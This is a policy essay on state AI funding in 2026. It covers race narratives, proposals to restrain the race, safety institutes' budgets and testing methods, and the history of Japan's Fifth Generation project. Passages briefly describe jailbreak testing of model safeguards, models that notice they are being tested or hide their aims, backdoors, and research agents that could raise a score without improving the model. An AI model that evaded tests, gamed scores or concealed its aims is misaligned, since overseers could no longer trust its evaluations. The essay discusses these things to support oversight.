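The commission's idea attracted much more attention than funding. Within days, Asia Business Daily told Korean readers about a "Manhattan Project-level" programme, correctly describing it as a recommendation. China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, also described it as a recommendation and quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive.

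By February 2026, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee was treating the recommendation as an existing programme. Its action plan described American research programmes as part of an "AGI Manhattan Project" and used this to help justify a proposed superintelligence institute. The United States had no such AGI programme, though the mistake is understandable because the White House itself had made the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

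The same process also works in the other direction. In its memo, the think tank describes two Chinese institutes as national AGI programmes, points out that the United States has none, and calls for moonshots. Each government can then cite the other's plans as proof that its own country is falling behind. Qian calls this mistaking ambitions for achievements.

The race can become real even if the original evidence for it was poor. If enough governments fund AGI because they think others are doing so, they will eventually be right. A symbolic programme can therefore do harm even if it produces no AGI at home, because it may persuade a rival to start a serious programme.

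### Proposals to restrain the race

The opponents of a race in 2026 mostly accept that very capable AI may come soon, and want limits for that reason. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

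Burnham disagrees with supporters of a race mainly about who benefits from being first. He argues that a country gains no advantage from an AGI it can't control, and that if the system escapes, it matters little which country built it. He also thinks that rivals could agree on some limits. Supporters of a race can answer that a declaration won't bind anyone. An American company that paused could check its own compliance, but not that of a secret laboratory in China.

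Sanders and Casar go much further. Their bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. They reject the idea that the winner would gain a lasting advantage, because they see superintelligence as a danger to everyone, including the country that builds it. Reason (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that Casar in November called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is easier to defend, since self-improvement is the mechanism that could turn a short lead into a long one.

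The usual objection to an American ban is that it would let China win. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the argument that the United States should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't do so unless China does, and China won't. The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that China won't slow down, which Americans often make without knowing much about China.

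The evidence is mixed on whether China would restrain its AI development. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always be "under human control", which is almost exactly Burnham's position. In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Four days later, after meeting Xi, Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. But Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have shown no intention of slowing down while American companies lead. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development, the state-run newspaper Global Times alleged a "hidden agenda" to hold China back, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.

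The suspicion has some basis. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should make their lead as large as possible. Chinese leaders could reasonably take that as a plan to keep China behind. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt safe enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, a country that is ahead can always argue for extending its lead instead of slowing down.

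A narrow agreement may be more realistic than a general slowdown. It could limit AI that improves itself and require outside checks on the largest training runs, which need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide completely. Such an agreement would have little effect on most of what the two governments fund. AI Plus could still bring software to Chinese factories, and Genesis could still help American scientists look for cancer drugs. The companies building the most advanced AI would bear most of the burden, and they would have a strong incentive to warn that the other country was cheating.

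## Public money for AI safety research and testing

An agreement to check the largest AI models would be useless without people who know how to check them, and governments employ very few. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-funded public tester. The British science and technology ministry has budgeted £60 million a year for it until 2030 (DSIT, 2025), about a thirty-fifth of what South Korea proposed to spend on GPUs for 2027. AI companies are much richer than any safety institute and already do a lot of safety work, so a finance minister could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for more.

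### The economic argument

The usual argument for public funding is that safety research benefits many people besides the company that pays for it. Suppose a company spends $50 million learning how to tell whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. If the company publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, and people everywhere are a little safer. The company gets only a small part of this benefit, so it will turn down some research that would be worth the money to the world as a whole. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay more dangerous than they need to be. Companies do publish safety research, partly for their reputation and to attract staff, but they have the most reason to pay for work that also improves their products.

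Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the world should be willing to spend up to that much each year to remove the danger. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, because its shareholders aren't liable for the rest. Its own expected loss is only $500 million a year, so that is the most it would make sense for the company to spend. This gap exists only for accidents that cost more than the company is worth.

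If both steps are right, companies spend too little on preventing the worst accidents, but taxpayers need not make up the difference. A government could require companies to buy insurance, or charge them for tests, as the United States charges drug companies for reviewing new medicines. Five large developers could cover the British institute's entire budget by paying £12 million each, a small expense for companies of their size. Fees are less suitable for research that no particular company has caused or ordered, so the case for public money is stronger for alignment research than for routine testing.

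The state also has to spend the money well. DSIT estimates that each pound spent on public research produces £8 of net benefits in the long run, but this is an average over all of British science and doesn't measure the return on alignment research. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues more specifically for a government team that can "produce answers the market won't". For example, American officials may need to know whether a Chinese model contains a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets its makers in, but American developers have little reason to find out and tell them.

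Sceptics point out that the companies have the best models and most of the best researchers. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and the leading companies pay their senior researchers much more. Access is a bigger problem than pay, because companies that let public researchers study their unreleased models can withdraw that access. But researchers can study open-weight models without permission, and these are only months behind the best publicly available ones.

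A minister who subsidises faster AI development can also use public safety work to deflect criticism, by pointing to the safety institute whenever someone objects. Some safety research itself speeds up development. Training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research and was later used to turn language models into ChatGPT. Neither problem has a complete solution, but a ministry can favour research with little commercial value, such as ways to detect hidden aims in models, and let its testers publish unfavourable findings about the companies it supports.

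### What the British institute does with a model

The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by 2026 and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. Testers often want a version with weakened safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss anthrax may still contain a lot of information about it. Developers frequently provide such versions to the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

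The testers then give the model tasks to do. In cybersecurity, they may give it a practice network and see how far it can break in. In biology, they may ask it to work out why a laboratory procedure failed and compare its answer with those of experts. The institute runs its tests on Inspect, its own software, which anyone can download. Inspect presents the task, lets the model use tools such as a command line, records each step and scores the result.

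A low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. The same model can do much better with other tools, more time or clearer instructions, so testers have to try several setups before concluding that it can't do something. They also have to read the records. According to IFP, evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or tried every answer, and whether a failure came from a faulty question.

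Agents are harder to test because they act as well as answer. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent can make the correct booking but also make a huge mistake along the way, which a test that checks only the booking will miss. Kapoor thinks there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

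Other testers attack the safeguards. They look for a jailbreak, a way of writing requests that gets a model to answer questions it should refuse. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took the experts about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. This comparison shows that safeguards can improve, but not how much of the improvement came from public testing.

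The institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer can fix the problem before release. But the institute can't require a fix or block the release. American road safety officials, by contrast, crash-test cars, publish the results and set standards that carmakers have to meet. Without binding standards, AI testing prevents harm only when a company chooses to act on the results. Testing is still worth doing, because a company can't fix a fault that nobody has found, and a government that later wants to set standards will need people who know how to measure compliance.

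The institute's budget, which had been growing, fell from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million, an amount DSIT describes as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2%, the same £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £57 million bought three years earlier. Meanwhile, the models can work on a task for days, so testing them thoroughly takes longer and needs more computing power.

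### Grants for alignment and for proofs

The AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers to find ways of building models that behave well in the first place, through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Its partners include Canada's safety institute, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which provides computing time. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It is a good sign that companies will pay for research their rivals can use, though the sum is tiny for OpenAI.

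Applicants choose from a published list of research problems, some of which are meant for people who have never worked on AI. Complexity theorists, for example, can study whether a weak judge can reliably check a much stronger system's work. Specialists review the proposals. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. If the whole £27 million had gone to the first 60 projects, the average would have been £450,000, enough to fund two or three researchers for a year or two. Most of the projects started in 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

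The institute has a smaller fund for problems closer to daily use. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund for work such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Each project can receive up to £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25 projects.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the British government, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that aims to let people use a powerful AI without having to trust it. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must not happen, such as a hospital losing power. The AI would propose each action along with a proof that the chance of breaking a rule is below a set limit. A much simpler program, the "gatekeeper", would check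 the proof and block the action if the proof failed. The gatekeeper is meant to enforce the rules even if the AI has the wrong aims.

A proof about a mathematical model of the grid applies to the real grid only if the two behave alike. Engineers understand grids well enough to try this, but nobody knows how to write such a model of human society, so the method would be little help with an AI that gives political advice.

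ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose teams and change plans. Safeguarded AI originally included £18 million for a new organisation that would train AI systems for the programme. ARIA dropped this plan in late 2025, when general models were getting much better at mathematics and a specialised one looked less necessary. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, the chair of its board calls the willingness to redirect money the essence of good stewardship where both risk and reward are high. So far, Safeguarded AI has mostly produced theory and software tools, and no gatekeeper seems to be running an important system yet.

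### Japan's "Science of AI"

Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) is considering support for the study of AI itself. *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (2026), a MEXT discussion draft of 29 June, distinguishes three areas. "AI for Science" uses AI to speed up research, for example on new materials. "Science for AI" uses mathematics, physics or brain research to build better AI. "Science of AI" investigates why models have the abilities they do, where their limits are, and how people can predict and control what they do.

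The ministry lists 13 likely directions for research on AI. About half concern understanding or safety, including the internal workings of models, abilities that emerge as models grow, the measurement of abilities, control, and alignment. The others would mostly make AI better or cheaper, for instance through new designs, stronger reasoning and lower energy use. The officials stress that the list is not ranked. They cite the American AI Action Plan, which has a section on interpretability and control, as an example to learn from.

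Their reasons are partly industrial. They want Japan to have "strategic autonomy" in AI, and ask whether the country will only use AI as a tool or also understand it well enough to invent new kinds. They also recognise that basic research needs a different kind of funding from product development, because theorists need steady support for years, while engineers should work in quick cycles and change course often.

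The draft contains no new budget, but the ministry already pays for related work. The National Institute of Informatics gets 800 million yen (about $5 million) in the 2026 budget for research on transparent and reliable generative AI, and a supplementary budget for 2025 added 4.7 billion yen. The institute trains its own language models and publishes them with their training data, which partly answers the objection that only companies have the models. If one of these models behaves strangely, any researcher can search the data for the cause, which is impossible with Claude, GPT and most downloadable models.

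The ministry's larger AI programmes focus less on safety. The research institute RIKEN has 2.7 billion yen for its AI centre, whose work includes the mathematics of machine learning, AI for the physical world and medical uses. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) has 9.4 billion yen for a network of about 340 projects at universities and institutes. Seven of those projects are in an area called "trusted AI systems", although others may also deal with safety.

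The proposal's main risk is that nobody can clearly separate "Science of AI" from "Science for AI", as the officials point out. An experiment on how models reason can help people control them or help a company build a stronger one. If both areas share a budget, the research with commercial value will probably attract more industry support and get most of the money. A separate budget for understanding and control would prevent this, even if a few projects ended up in the wrong budget.

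### Seven budgets compared

Official figures make only a rough comparison possible.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Share of the government's AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million | Over 100 technical staff | 7–15% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million, before the 2026 increase | No clear public figure | 2% |
| US centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute | $10 million | No clear public figure | 0.3% |
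| EU AI Office | About €3 million for outside help with safety testing | Over 125, many of whom do other work | 0.3% |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | About 41 million rupees | No clear public figure | 0.2% |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | No clear public figure | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 | Perhaps 0.06% |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No clear public figure | A few dozen in 2025 | Unknown |

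The institute's share of British AI spending depends on what counts as AI spending. UKRI, the main public research funder, is putting £1.6 billion into AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute's budget is 15% of that. Adding the £2 billion that ministers set aside for their AI action plan over the same period lowers the share to about 7%.

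Canada's 2024 budget gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, out of an AI package of C$2.4 billion. In 2026 the government promised another C$50 million for tracking new risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models, according to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. If spread over five years, this would double the institute's budget to C$20 million a year. The strategy promises the same amount to help artists and other creators use AI. A separate certification programme is supposed to help Canadians recognise trustworthy AI products.

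The American centre got $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for AI in 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP puts the centre's funding at $15 million because it also counts a loan from a government technology fund. The 0.3% is a share of non-defence AI research in 2025 and would be smaller if that total included military projects.

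The European figure is based on a contract worth about €9 million over roughly three years, compared with the €1 billion a year the Commission says it invests in AI. The figure excludes the salaries of the AI Office's safety staff. India set aside 204.6 million rupees over five years for safe and trusted AI, out of 103.7 billion rupees for its whole AI programme.

The Korean institute is part of the public laboratory ETRI, and its budget is hard to separate from the laboratory's. If its 30 planned employees cost 200 million won each, including equipment and overheads, it would need 6 billion won a year. That would buy about 16 of the 10,080 GPUs in the 2027 order, less than a quarter of one rack. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even twice the budget would buy less than half a rack. Britain's £60 million would buy about 280 of the GPUs.

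Some of the Korean institute's recent public work is inexpensive. The institute publishes a quarterly forecast, and for the May 2026 edition it analysed three months of news coverage of AI safety and found that "governance" was the most central word. It is also preparing a Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report* with 26 domestic examples, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). Such work can help officials and companies, but they learn little from it about what a new model can do.

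These percentages omit most research grants, so none covers everything a government spends on safety. They are also calculated from different totals. South Korea's AI budget includes GPUs and data centres, which makes its safety share look smaller than the American one, whose total covers only research. The difference between 0.2% and 0.3% is therefore not meaningful. The gap between Britain and most of the others is probably real, because no plausible correction would eliminate it.

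IFP also argues for more American money by calculating that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its total budget as Britain does. That figure seems too high. Britain spends about £1.4 trillion a year in total and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so Britain's £60 million corresponds to about $300 million, which is still 30 times what Congress appropriated for the centre in 2026.

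### What happened to the American centre

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the 2025 renaming as a turn towards innovation and science. The centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities, but it also began studying foreign AI and became the companies' main contact in the government.

This worked quite well for almost a year. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new mandate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Every major American developer was now taking part, but participation was voluntary and the centre had no permanent basis in law. The *Great American Artificial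 Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), has a section on the centre, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

The centre had already started losing directors. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, moved and gave up his Anthropic shares to run it, but the White House pushed him out after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since run the centre alongside his main job.

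The agreements also lost much of their public value in June, when President Trump ordered a new system of classified tests for AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government can ask developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before their release to selected partners. The federation wants outside experts at federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards, because otherwise nobody independent can catch mistakes.

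Officials told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House was still completing the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. After Trump signed it, they told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a bank would help criminals, but hiding the rules is much harder to justify. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

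In the autumn the centre got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House planned to move three of its senior officials closer to the president's AI advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, staff had instructions to report there informally. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money. The move could also weaken the centre's findings, because the White House wants American AI to dominate and has little reason to publicise the faults of an American model.

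AI companies are arranging their own checks. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six of them signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits, according to Arnold & Porter. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. A company that pays for an audit can choose another auditor the next year, even if the first was very good. A public tester doesn't depend on the company for its income, which is one of the best arguments for having one.

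The administration's budget request for 2027 would raise the centre's funding to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $5 million of the increase was for work that included publishing evaluations of frontier models, but officials told the centre to stop publishing them two months after the request. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more resources for the centre.

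IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic tests and standards, and $84 million for all the centre's tasks under the White House plan. Three times as much money would help the centre hire people, but the public would learn little more about the models if the centre still couldn't publish. Permission to publish may therefore be more useful than another $10 million.

### If AI agents do the research

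These budgets mostly assume that people will do the work, an assumption that may soon be out of date. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

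The failures were easy to work on in one important way, because the researchers already knew how to measure them, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. Agents can't yet work this way on whether a model is hiding its aims, because nobody has a reliable score for that. Their scores on the *TASTE* test of safety proposals indicate that they are also poor judges of which research is worth doing. Models later became better at research, but apparently not at choosing it. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

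A safety institute should therefore spend a larger share of its money on computing. IFP's $84 million budget allots only about $5.7 million to it. The Korean government values a year's use of an Nvidia B200 at about $59,000, so the $350,000 that IFP allows for one technical employee would pay for about six of these GPUs for a year. Six GPUs are far too few to train a frontier model, but agents could use them to run many experiments on small models.

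The institute would still need people, but for different jobs. They would have to turn vague worries, such as hidden aims, into tests that agents can work on. They would also have to keep a second set of tests secret, because an agent that tries hundreds of methods may find one that improves the score without improving the model. If the agents themselves might have the wrong aims, people would have to check their code and data before anyone used the results in a more powerful system.

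Choosing between proposals is another job for people, and a ministry can improve it cheaply by having three reviewers vote. If each reviewer agrees with the experts 77% of the time, which is *TASTE*'s estimate for people, and they make their mistakes independently, their majority decision will agree about 87% of the time. Three models that each agree 60% of the time, the best model's original score, would reach only about 65% under the same assumption, and probably less, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes. But a panel that needs a day for each proposal can assess only about 200 a year, and a group of AI agents could write that many in an afternoon.

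## What earlier state programmes for advanced computing achieved

Governments have funded work on thinking machines before, and enough time has passed to judge the results. The closest precedent is the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched in 1982 and ended in March 1993. Engineers had defined the first four generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips, but MITI wanted the fifth to be defined by its ability to reason.

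*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, traces the project to a change in MITI's aims. By the end of the 1970s, Japan had caught up with most foreign computer technology. MITI then decided that its national projects should develop leading technologies, and accepted that some would fail.

### Machines for logic

MITI and the Japanese computer makers set up a research institute, ICOT, with around 100 young engineers. ICOT chose logic programming, in which a person writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in most programming the person writes the steps for the computer to carry out. For example, the computer can deduce that Anna is Clara's grandmother if it is told that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The researchers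 hoped that, with enough facts and rules, logic programming could settle legal questions or help to design circuits.

Ordinary computers were slow at logical deduction, so ICOT built special ones. It started with a single-user workstation and ended with parallel machines that had about 1,000 processors in total, according to its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*. The target was between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of deduction) per second. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

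In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum co-wrote a book warning the United States about the Japanese challenge. Ten years later, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) evaluated what ICOT had built. The hardware only just met its target, reaching about 150 million inferences per second, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe thought the system for programming it was excellent. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The computer makers lost their enthusiasm because customers had nothing useful to run and the software depended on Prolog, a programming language few companies used.

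Most of the outside experts who assessed the project in 1992 were logic programmers themselves. Shapiro (1992), one of them, compared their workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. One speaker after another praised ICOT and urged the ministry to keep it open. Their praise is therefore weak evidence, but their criticism is more convincing. Most of them thought the software would matter more than the hardware in the long run, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) also found that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

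Shapiro thought the applications had shown that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than other methods. ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, without people who needed them. He proposed paying about 50 outside research groups 10 million yen a year each to use the software on their own problems. That would have cost about a tenth of the project's average annual budget.

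Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the project's economic impact at "probably close to zero". He reasonably thought this was the wrong test for basic research. He also thought the impact would probably become enormous later, but after more than thirty years it has not.

### Why ordinary computers won

Kahaner's figures show the speed of a single ICOT processor quadrupling about every three years. But ordinary microprocessors were improving at a similar pace, and sales in the millions paid for the next design. A specialised machine with a few hundred users could not keep up for long. American companies had the same experience with Lisp machines, which were built for another AI programming language and had sold perhaps 7,000 units by 1988.

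The special hardware also kept people from using the software, because a university that wanted to try ICOT's larger programs needed one of ICOT's machines. The project had set out to surpass ordinary computers, but from April 1993 MITI paid for two more years of work, mainly to move the software onto ordinary computers running Unix, a widely used operating system.

Even a much faster logic machine would not have solved the deeper problem that people had to write down the facts and rules it used. A rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, injured birds and birds in cages, and most everyday knowledge is like this. Today's models learn from huge amounts of text and images instead. ICOT was right that AI would need thousands of processors working in parallel, but these processors now mostly multiply numbers rather than apply rules of logic.

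### The American and British responses

The United States answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA, which ran the programme, wanted progress at every level, from chips to AI software. To give the work a purpose that soldiers and lawmakers could understand, it also promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals plan battles.

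The vehicle could follow a road by the mid-1980s, but it was slow, and shadows could confuse it. DARPA stopped the vehicle programme before the decade ended. The wider programme was originally meant to develop machine intelligence, but new managers cut much of the AI research and moved towards fast parallel computers. The work that survived was mostly on faster computing, and fast parallel computers became the main aim of federal computing policy in the early 1990s.

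Some of the AI work lasted. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept developing robot vehicles, and their successors helped found the self-driving car industry about twenty years later. DARPA also supported early work on speech recognition. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the military used an AI planning program to schedule transport, and officials later credited it with saving more than DARPA had ever spent on AI. The claim deserves some caution because they were judging their own agency's work, but even a fraction of those savings would be a good return.

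Britain had a chance to join the Japanese project and sent a delegation to Tokyo in October 1981, but it decided to start its own programme, called Alvey. The government approved Alvey in 1983, and the research ran from 1984 to 1990. It cost about £350 million, of which companies paid around £150 million. The money went to chip technology, software engineering, knowledge-based systems (programs that apply rules collected from experts) and better ways for people to use computers. Most projects brought companies and universities together.

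The government's evaluators found that the Alvey programme had built up research skills and taught companies and universities to work together. But it had not made the British computer industry competitive. In 1990, the programme's last year, the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. Alvey paid for research but did little to help British companies find the money and customers they needed to turn research into products.

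### Memory chips and the advantage of coming second

South Korea had far more success with memory chips in the same decade. In 1983 Samsung decided to make DRAM, licensed a design from the American company Micron, and had a working 64-kilobit chip by the end of the year. Samsung was about four years behind the leaders and lost money for several years. In 1986 the government brought Samsung and its two main Korean rivals together with the public laboratory ETRI to develop a 4-megabit chip, and paid a large part of the cost. By about 1993, Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

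The South Korean state deserves only part of the credit for the country's success in chips. Samsung took most of the risk by building factories before it had a competitive product. It was also lucky, because a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up the price of Japanese chips just as Korean ones were becoming good enough to sell.

The Korean companies also had an easier task than ICOT because other companies had already made a 64-kilobit chip. They knew what the chip had to do and roughly what buyers would pay. They could license designs, hire experienced engineers and take a competitor's chip apart. Officials could measure progress by how many months the companies were behind. A government in that position mainly has to be patient and provide cheap financing, and it can stop funding the companies if the gap doesn't shrink.

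Nobody at ICOT could know whether logic programming would lead to useful reasoning. The engineers could meet every technical target and still be using the wrong method, which is roughly what happened. When the right method is uncertain, it makes more sense to fund several and then move the money to the ones that work.

South Korea's state-backed frontier model is closer to the memory chip case, since American and Chinese companies have already built the kind of model South Korea is trying to build. Research on AGI beyond language models is closer to the Fifth Generation project. But a follower in AI has less time to catch up than Samsung had. A new generation of memory chip appeared about every three years, whereas the best AI models change every few months. Samsung could also sell a slightly older chip at a lower price, while a slightly weaker Korean model has to compete with Chinese models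 that are free to download.

### What economists have found

Individual successes and failures are weak evidence of whether industrial policy works in general. A government may choose industries that would have grown anyway and take credit for their growth. It may also rescue dying industries, which makes its help look useless or harmful. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017) described the evidence as "anecdotal, mixed, and piecemeal".

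One of the best studies since then, *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), examines South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979. President Park Chung-hee's government chose six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. State-directed banks lent to them at interest rates about five percentage points below normal, and they also got tax breaks and cheaper imports.

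Lane compares how the targeted industries changed after 1972 with how other Korean manufacturing industries changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a worldwide boom. It works only if the two groups would have developed similarly without the policy. Lane's data support this assumption, because the two groups' output grew at similar rates between 1967 and 1972. Park's motive also supports it. He wanted the materials for a weapons industry because he feared that American troops would leave, so he was not simply backing industries that were already growing quickly.

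Output in the targeted industries rose 128% relative to the others, so if output in an untargeted industry doubled, output in a typical targeted one more than quadrupled. Value added per worker rose 17% more, and prices were almost 10% lower. The targeted products were also about 11 percentage points more likely to become ones in which South Korea had an export advantage. This advantage was strongest in the 1980s, after the subsidies had ended, so an evaluation in 1976 would have missed much of the benefit.

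Some of the other estimates are less impressive. Data that start earlier but use broader manufacturing categories show a gain in output of about 77%. In the 1980s, factories in the targeted industries were at most 6% more productive than others after Lane accounted for labour and equipment. The drive seems to have made these industries much bigger but only slightly more efficient.

Lane does not measure what the drive cost or whether the whole economy gained. The subsidised loans made up half of all domestic credit, so even a large success may have been expensive. Other studies are less favourable, including one Lane cites on Japan from 1955 to 1990, which found no positive link between government support and an industry's growth. South Korea in the 1970s was also a dictatorship that could direct banks in ways a democracy can't easily copy.

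The choice of industries is the most important limit on applying Lane's results to AGI. Korean planners picked industries that were "technologically within reach" and used Japan's earlier plans as a blueprint. Experts can misjudge what is within reach, as the World Bank did in 1969 when it concluded that South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". But steelmaking already existed, so Lane's results are good evidence that a capable state can speed up industrial catch-up, and almost no evidence that it can choose the right way to invent something.

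### Hardware outlasts the research

The Japanese and American programmes both promised intelligent machines but delivered computers. One reason is that hardware has clear targets. An official can check whether a machine performs 100 million inferences per second, but not whether a project is halfway to building a machine that can reason. When money is short or a deadline is close, managers protect the hardware work because they can show it to visitors.

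South Korea's recent budgets look similar, with trillions of won for GPUs and no public sign that the AGI research programme has begun. But hardware is a better investment now than in the 1980s. More computing power has reliably produced better models, and a GPU bought for a failed project can do other work, whereas ICOT's machines were of little use outside logic programming. A ministry that concentrates on hardware can still neglect its research aims, particularly in fields such as alignment, where research produces no machine to show. Anyone can check for this by comparing a programme's spending on research and equipment over several years.

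### Rivals copy plans before results exist

Britain and the United States committed to their own advanced computing programmes about nine years before Japan's ICOT finished its prototype. The European Community started a joint research programme called ESPRIT in 1984, and Sweden founded a computer science institute in 1985, both partly in response to Japan. The American programme cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had prompted it.

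Some countries also copied Japan's method, logic programming. *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, by a foreign visitor to ICOT's final conference, credits Japan's commitment with raising interest in logic programming and producing sizable projects in the United States. Japan's decision had made the method look more promising before anyone had evidence that it would work.

Governments have less excuse today for reacting to a rival's announced plans. In 1983 they had to judge Japan by its plans, but now they can test most rival models on the day of release. Private companies also lead the field now, whereas governments paid for most basic AI research in 1982, so a country that responds to another government's announcement may be copying a government that is itself behind those companies.

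### Plans tied to one method

During the ten-year programme that MITI began in 1982, ICOT wrote detailed plans for each stage only when the previous one was ending, and the ministry negotiated the budget every year. When Prolog proved unsuitable for parallel machines, the researchers designed a new logic language, but the reviews never led ICOT to abandon logic programming. An institute full of specialists in one method is unlikely to conclude that the method is wrong, so regular reviews help only if the reviewers can move money to another method.

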